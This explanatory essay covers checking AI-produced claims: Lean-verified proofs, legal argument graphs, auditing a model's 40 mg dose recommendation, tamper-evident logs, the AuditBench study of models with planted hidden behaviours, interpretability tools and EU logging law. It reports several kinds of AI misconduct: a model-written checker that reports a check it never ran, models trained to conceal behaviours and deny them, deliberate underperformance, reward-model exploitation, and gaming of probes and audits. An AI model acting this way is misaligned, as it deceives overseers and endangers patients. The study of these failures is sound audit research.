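On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long had fast methods for calculating the determinants of large tables. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable method, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires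 grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's release consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. A Chinese news report, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), gives the length of OpenAI's Lean version as about 440,000 lines. Hardly anyone could check that much reasoning by hand, but Lean's kernel checks all of it. The complexity theorist Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

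Experience with other AI-written mathematics supports him. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but someone has to read the statement and its definitions to find out whether it means what people take it to mean. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated the danger of a mismatch using Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of whole numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis changed the requirement that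 two primes add up to the target so that their sum minus the target had to equal 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof because the altered statement is true, even though it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every automatic check, including a check by a separately written kernel. Automatic checks caught the other tricks, such as adding a false statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

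These faults also occur outside demonstrations. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) examined a project that claimed to prove P = NP. The project's Lean proofs were valid, but what they proved does not imply that P = NP. A software package called *p_ne_np* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP and lists two axioms. Its conclusion is only as reliable as those axioms, and P versus NP remains open.

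Formal checking still greatly reduces a reader's work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that names its twelve main results, so a reader can compare twelve statements with the paper instead of checking 249 pages of argument. The reader must also check the definitions those statements use. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that humans still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals. The kernel could also contain a bug, as Lean's once did, but an error is less likely to go undetected if a second, independently written kernel also accepts the proof.

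### Translating ordinary arguments into logic

A developer could translate the hospital's reasoning into Lean too. If the patient's kidneys work normally, and 40 mg is safe for everyone whose kidneys work normally, then 40 mg is safe for this patient. Lean's kernel would accept this step. But the premises are the doubtful parts, and Lean can't verify them because that takes medical evidence, such as a blood test. Translation also requires an exact definition of "safe", and doctors may disagree about which risks the definition should allow.

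Bowers and Ludäscher use a looser kind of logic for legal reasoning, where both sides have arguments but neither has a proof. They apply it to *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, in which the US Supreme Court considered whether a disability campaigner could sue a hotel over its website if she never meant to stay there. A model converted 164 pages of legal briefs into a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 attack links and 40 support links. Other software can then calculate which arguments are defensible. Under one common rule, an argument is defensible if every argument that attacks it is defeated by a defensible argument.

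This calculation is reliable only if the graph represents the briefs accurately. If the graph omits an attack, the calculation can accept a bad argument. The model's arguments are linked to passages in the briefs that a lawyer can look up, but experts would still have to confirm the legal content.

The model also wrote a program to check the graph. The program verifies that every link joins two arguments in the file. It then prints "Temporal consistency verified" for any graph, although the code shown in the paper never compares the dates of the briefs. A user would therefore see a successful result for a check the program never ran. This is another case of semantic laundering, with the checking program as the trusted interface. An auditor should use checking software that doesn't come from the system under examination, or at least read the code that system wrote.

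### A justification that was not the cause

A record can soundly justify a claim but, like an unfaithful reasoning trace, not give the actual reason the model made it. For example, the model might have chosen 40 mg because the user suggested it, then assembled the laboratory report, the guideline and a valid derivation to support that dose.

Bowers and Ludäscher accept this and reply that the cause often doesn't matter. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and justification, which is why others should believe it. A model may discover an answer by any means, including a guess, as long as it supplies evidence others can verify. For example, 474,397,531 is prime whether the model calculated that or guessed it.

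The reply works for mathematics because a false claim can't obtain an equally good record. No composite number has a valid Pratt certificate. In medicine and law, a capable model may be able to assemble a respectable case for either answer by choosing which studies or precedents to include. Suppose an auditor starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and the system can produce a record that passes inspection for 90% of true claims. If it can also do so for 60% of false ones, a passing record raises the auditor's credence only to

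0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

If the system can produce a passing record for only 1% of false claims, the credence rises to about 0.99. An auditor can estimate this rate by asking the system to justify claims known to be false and measuring the share of its records that pass.

A justification is enough when the user needs only the answer and a wrong answer is unlikely to pass the checks, but not when someone needs to know how the system reaches its answers. If the model chose 40 mg because the user suggested it, it may recommend a dangerous dose to the next user who suggests one. A reader couldn't detect this risk from the first patient's record, even if the justification in it is sound.

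Developers can narrow the gap by making the answer depend on the record. In a truth maintenance system, the program can call the dose safe only while belief 4 is in, so the laboratory report is part of what causes the answer. An auditor can confirm this by withdrawing the report and checking that the program drops the conclusion. If a language model supplies the entries, however, the model still determines which entries the software considers. If it leaves out the patient's earlier reaction to the drug, the dose can be wrong even when every recorded justification is sound.

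## What can an outside auditor establish, and what stands in the way?

Suppose a patient reacts badly to 40 mg of a drug. A language model had recommended that dose, citing the laboratory report and the guideline, but only after the doctor typed, "I was thinking of 40 mg." A regulator asks an outside auditor why the model recommended the dose and whether it will make the same mistake with other patients. With good records, the auditor can often answer the first question. The second is much harder because it concerns future conversations.

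### Auditing one disputed answer

The auditor would work through five steps:

1. Fix the version. The auditor finds out which model answered, and with which system prompt, settings and search tools. This takes deployment records from the hospital and from the developer, who may have updated the model without the hospital noticing.
2. Recover the inputs. The auditor collects the whole conversation, every document and tool result the model received, and the original reasoning trace. This takes the hospital's logs, permission to read a patient's records, and the developer's help if the hospital saw only a summary of the trace.
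3. Rerun the conversation. The auditor runs it many times with the doctor's remark and many times without it. If the model recommends 40 mg in 92 of 100 runs with the remark and 35 of 100 without it, the remark made the recommendation much more likely. The auditor only has to send prompts, but they must go to the version that gave the answer, which the developer may have retired.
4. Test the stated reasons. A pharmacist checks the report and the guideline. The auditor then removes the report from the prompt, or changes a step in the trace, to see whether the recommendation changes. Anyone who can send prompts can remove the report, but changing the trace requires a control that developers may not offer to outsiders.
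5. Look for causes inside. With the model's parameters (its "weights") and activations, the auditor can use probes and attribution graphs. With the training data, they can look for the source of a mistaken belief.

After the third step, the auditor can say that the doctor's remark affected the recommendation. The fifth step might explain how, but when auditing a single answer, complete records and a working copy of the old version are more useful than access to the weights.

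### Keeping a log that nobody can quietly change

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a way to keep the records that the first two steps require. Software attached to the training and deployment systems writes an entry whenever someone registers a dataset, fine-tunes or evaluates a model, deploys it, or changes its prompt template. It can also record each request, each response, and each time a safety filter blocks something. People add entries for their decisions and the reasons for them, such as why they approved a release or waived a rule. Every entry includes the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

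In one example, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. An audit trail would show investigators which version was live, which prompt template it used and who had approved it, but they would still have to work out why the assistant gave that advice.

A hash chain makes changes to the trail visible. A hash function, here SHA-256, turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. The software calculates each entry's code from its contents together with the previous entry's code. With invented codes, shortened to four characters, a trail might look like this:

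| Entry | Event | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 7 passed its evaluation | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | A manager approved version 7 for adults | a41c | 09fe |
| 3 | The hospital deployed version 7 | 09fe | d772 |

Suppose the patient was a child, and someone later changes "adults" to "all patients" in entry 2. The code for the new text is 5b30, which doesn't match the recorded 09fe. If they replace that code too, entry 3 still refers to 09fe. An auditor who recalculates the codes in order will find the mismatch.

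A forger who controls the whole file can get around this by recalculating every later code. They can also delete the most recent entries, since no later entry refers to those codes. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain reveals these deletions, but it does so only if the auditor knows what the last code should be. For stronger protection, their design allows each organization to sign its entries and an outside service to store dated copies of the codes.

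An intact chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since someone wrote them. The codes will still match if entry 1 describes an evaluation that nobody ran, or if someone never recorded an event. The auditor therefore has to check important entries against something outside the log, for example by repeating the evaluation on a copy of version 7.

### Finding a fault that nobody has reported

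To find out whether the model will endanger other patients, the auditor has to search for a tendency without knowing what form it takes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents do this. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or deferring to users who are wrong.

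The researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so they trained the models not to. Some models learned by imitating answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. Others also received examples of confessions marked as bad, which made them harder to expose. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 combinations.

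The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools:

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
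| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. "Scaffolded" means another model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without that help, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. The agent never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

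Useful evidence also didn't always lead the agent to the right conclusion. Petri's summaries helped it find deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But they distracted it from behaviours it otherwise found, and its detections of a bias about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. When the summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, the agent mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy.

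The agent's success depended heavily on the model's training. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and from imitating discreet answers. The rate was 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had seen confessions marked as bad.

At these rates, a clean audit is only mildly reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model hides some bad behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to

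0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If it finds 22.2%, the chance falls only to 8.0%. Real audits also raise false alarms, which AuditBench can't measure because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. A stronger agent might do better than Haiku 4.5, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally.

### Interpretability as evidence for insurers and buyers

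*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, should supply the evidence for private assurance (outside audits, certification, insurance and purchasing rules). Methods such as RLHF improve a model's outputs without showing how it produces them, so a certificate based on outputs could cover a model that behaves well for bad reasons. Experiments that change a model's internal activity give evidence about what causes its behavior, and another party can repeat them.

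They want developers to build models from separable parts, with "audit hooks" that record which parts contributed to each decision. A certifier could then repeat the same experiment on every new version, an insurer could test how easily the safety-critical parts fail, and a buyer could require traceability by contract. They acknowledge that the tools don't yet scale to the largest models, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling explanation gives everyone false confidence even though it would fail close examination.

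AuditBench is evidence against relying on interpretability today. On the easiest group of models, five tools that look inside the model raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had seen confessions marked as bad, the same tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. An insurer who negotiated access to the weights would have learned less than one who used scaffolded prompts.

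The benchmark is a less direct test of what certifiers do, because they usually check a stated claim instead of searching for an unknown fault. Also, none of its models had the separable design that Sengupta and colleagues propose. Examining a model's internals did sometimes help the agent. In one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found internal features related to AI governance and asked about the subject. It detected the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, though with two of the scaffolded prompting tools it did so in 15.

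Access to the weights can also help an auditor without explaining how the model works. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave known behaviours to hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They attached the add-on to the AuditBench models, which it had not been trained on. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in their tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the real advantage may be small.

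The add-on's reports can give an auditor leads to investigate, but they are too unreliable to count as findings. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model that secretly exploited the biases of its reward model, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them. On two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, 33.0% of its reports mentioned deliberate underperformance or something like it, but so did 15.8% of its reports on similar models that did not underperform.

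Seth and Sankarapu, two of the three researchers who had proposed interpretability as assurance, took a more cautious position in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), calling interpretability "not yet mature enough" to provide assurance on its own. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or stays within a measured error rate. But such tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists verifying such absences among the field's open problems.

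One proposed pilot would test narrow claims, such as "this model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons". The developer would support the claim with a probe that detects such requests, an experiment showing that refusals drop when certain components are disabled, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training. A verifier would repeat all three tests, judge the results against minimum scores set in advance, and publish the outcome whether the claim passed or failed.

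The probe must score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, on scenarios in which a model conceals something. That may be hard to reach, since the probes Cooney and colleagues tested scored no more than 0.65 on models trained to conceal something. Passing would also support only the narrow claim. A similar test could show how a model resists false medical suggestions from users, but not that it holds no dangerous medical beliefs.

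### There is no answer key for beliefs

Researchers who plant a belief in a model know what an audit should find, but they don't know this for a model in public use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses the problem for a tool that translates a model's activity into sentences. Researchers can use other methods to check the tool's descriptions of ordinary behaviour, but not its descriptions of a hidden objective that nobody planted.

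The best remedy is to measure each tool's error rate on planted beliefs and publish it with every finding. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) does something similar with tasks such as recognizing that a hint misled a model or that a model made something up without saying so. Training the tool further improved all the measures at first but eventually harmed some of the audit results, so a tool can get better at its training task while becoming less useful to an auditor.

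The planted beliefs should vary in how the model acquired them. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in AuditBench's easiest group, and an auditor who tested the method only on that group would badly overrate it. Auditors can also make more modest claims, such as "the model recommended the doctor's dose in 92 of 100 runs" instead of "the model believed the doctor", so that others can check them.

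### Access, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have commercial reasons to keep weights and training data private. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that governance rules seem to assume with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. In each of their seven main cases, which include the EU AI Act and a California law, the evaluators' access was insufficient for at least one claim. The comparison involves a good deal of judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments on their full list against the legal texts.

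Secure enclaves, sealed parts of a computer, would let auditors run their programs on a model and take away only the results, not the weights. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible today for probes and smaller experiments on a model's components, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Above 400 billion parameters, they think the extra computation makes it impractical. Auditors of the largest models will probably have to choose the tests and watch the developer run them.

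Trade secrets also make it hard to trace a model that passes through several companies. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed reference to an entry in its private log and the hash of the relevant file. A hospital's auditor could then confirm, without seeing the training data, that the hospital received the same model the developer evaluated. The hash doesn't show whether the evaluation was sound, so someone bound by confidentiality still has to read the full record.

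Privacy conflicts with auditing more directly, because nobody can rerun a conversation from its hash. The most practical compromise is to keep hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail and the full text in a separate store with stricter rules. If an investigation justifies opening that store, the auditor can check the text against the hash, and the log can record who looked at it. The hospital also has to decide how long to keep the text. If it deletes conversations after one month, an auditor can't investigate harm that appears after two months.

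### Too many claims and too many versions

A widely used system makes far more claims than anyone can check, but an auditor can learn a lot from a random sample. If they check 3,000 claims and find none false, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are false, because a higher error rate would have produced at least one false claim in the sample more than 95% of the time:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

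The result doesn't depend on how many claims the system makes. But if it makes ten million a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 still means 10,000 false claims a day. The auditor should take extra samples where mistakes would do the most harm, such as drug doses for children. Random sampling also tends to miss faults with rare triggers, so it can't replace the kind of search that AuditBench tests.

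Retraining can make an audit's findings out of date. A developer might correct the model's tendency to follow doctors' suggestions and accidentally make it ignore their valid corrections. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained small models to resist pressure. Each finding should therefore include a hash identifying the exact version and configuration tested, and should lapse when either changes. Auditors can run a fixed set of tests after every update and repeat the full investigation only after large ones. Introspection adapters suit this repeated testing because one adapter works on many models derived from the same original, although a new original would need a new adapter.

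### AI auditors and the independence of auditors

Auditors will need AI to check large numbers of claims, but an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the model it audits. Two models that learned from much of the same text could both wrongly accept a supplement manufacturer's press release. Using two AI auditors may not solve this. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 false claims. If their mistakes are independent, about four claims will get past both. If they make the same mistakes, all 20 will, and the second auditor will increase confidence in the audit without catching any more false claims.

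An organization can measure how much two AI auditors' blind spots overlap by planting known errors in the material and counting how many both miss. Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap but won't remove it if their training data are similar. Questions that a measurement or a formal proof can settle are especially useful as tests, because the answers don't come from another model. People should also check a sample of the claims that the AI auditors approved, because the errors both auditors missed won't be among the claims they flagged.

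Human auditors can lack independence too. A firm has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays it and decides whether it gets access next year. Interpretability doesn't solve this weakness in a private market for assurance. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot with two sensible safeguards. An independent body would set the minimum scores, and the verifier would have to publish failures. They also note that the main evaluators are mostly in the United States and Britain, and suggest public funding and a wider choice of institutions.

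### Training a model to pass its audit

Any measure that decides whether a developer can sell a model gives the developer a reason to train the model to score well on that measure. If certificates depended on a probe, a developer could train the model to produce internal activity that satisfies the probe without changing what the model does. This can happen without intent to cheat, for example if developers keep whichever version scores best. AuditBench gives a simple example of this effect, since training its models not to confess made them confess far less often but left their hidden behaviours in place.

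Seth and Sankarapu rely on their three kinds of evidence to make gaming harder, since it is more difficult to train a model to satisfy all three than to satisfy one. They acknowledge that the evidence could be reproducible and still wrong. Auditors can also keep some tests secret, replace them regularly, and ask developers to declare which measures they used in training or in choosing a version of the model. A secret test protects only against training on that test, whether deliberate or accidental. If the model has learned a general habit of looking good to examiners, a new test of the same kind may not expose it.

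### What the law requires

The most relevant legal duty is in *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation.

This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed it in July 2026. The new dates are:

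- December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and some uses in the administration of justice;
- August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

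The Act's logs cover events, not beliefs. For biometric identification, Article 12 lists the minimum contents: when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems it gives no such list, and aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. If the hospital's system counted as high-risk, its log might read:

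| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Doctor opened the patient's record |
| 14:05 | System recommended 40 mg |
| 14:06 | Doctor accepted the recommendation |

Article 12 doesn't require a record of the system's credence that 40 mg was safe, the weight it gave to the laboratory report, or the effect of the doctor's remark. A provider could log the conversation and the sources, which would let an auditor rerun the case, but the article doesn't explicitly require this. A separate duty covers technical documentation, which should describe the system's algorithms, data, and training and testing processes, according to recital 71 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon. That would help an auditor understand how the developer built the system, but not why the system gave a particular answer.

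The 2026 regulation strengthens access for some audits. The EU's AI Office can now order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They exclude systems related to products under Annex I, so national authorities would oversee AI in a medical device.

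According to Seth and Sankarapu, California's law on frontier models, SB-53, relies on disclosure and incident reports, whereas an earlier bill that the governor vetoed would have required third parties to assess safety. Neither SB-53, as they describe it, nor Article 12 requires a developer to record what a model believed when it gave an answer.
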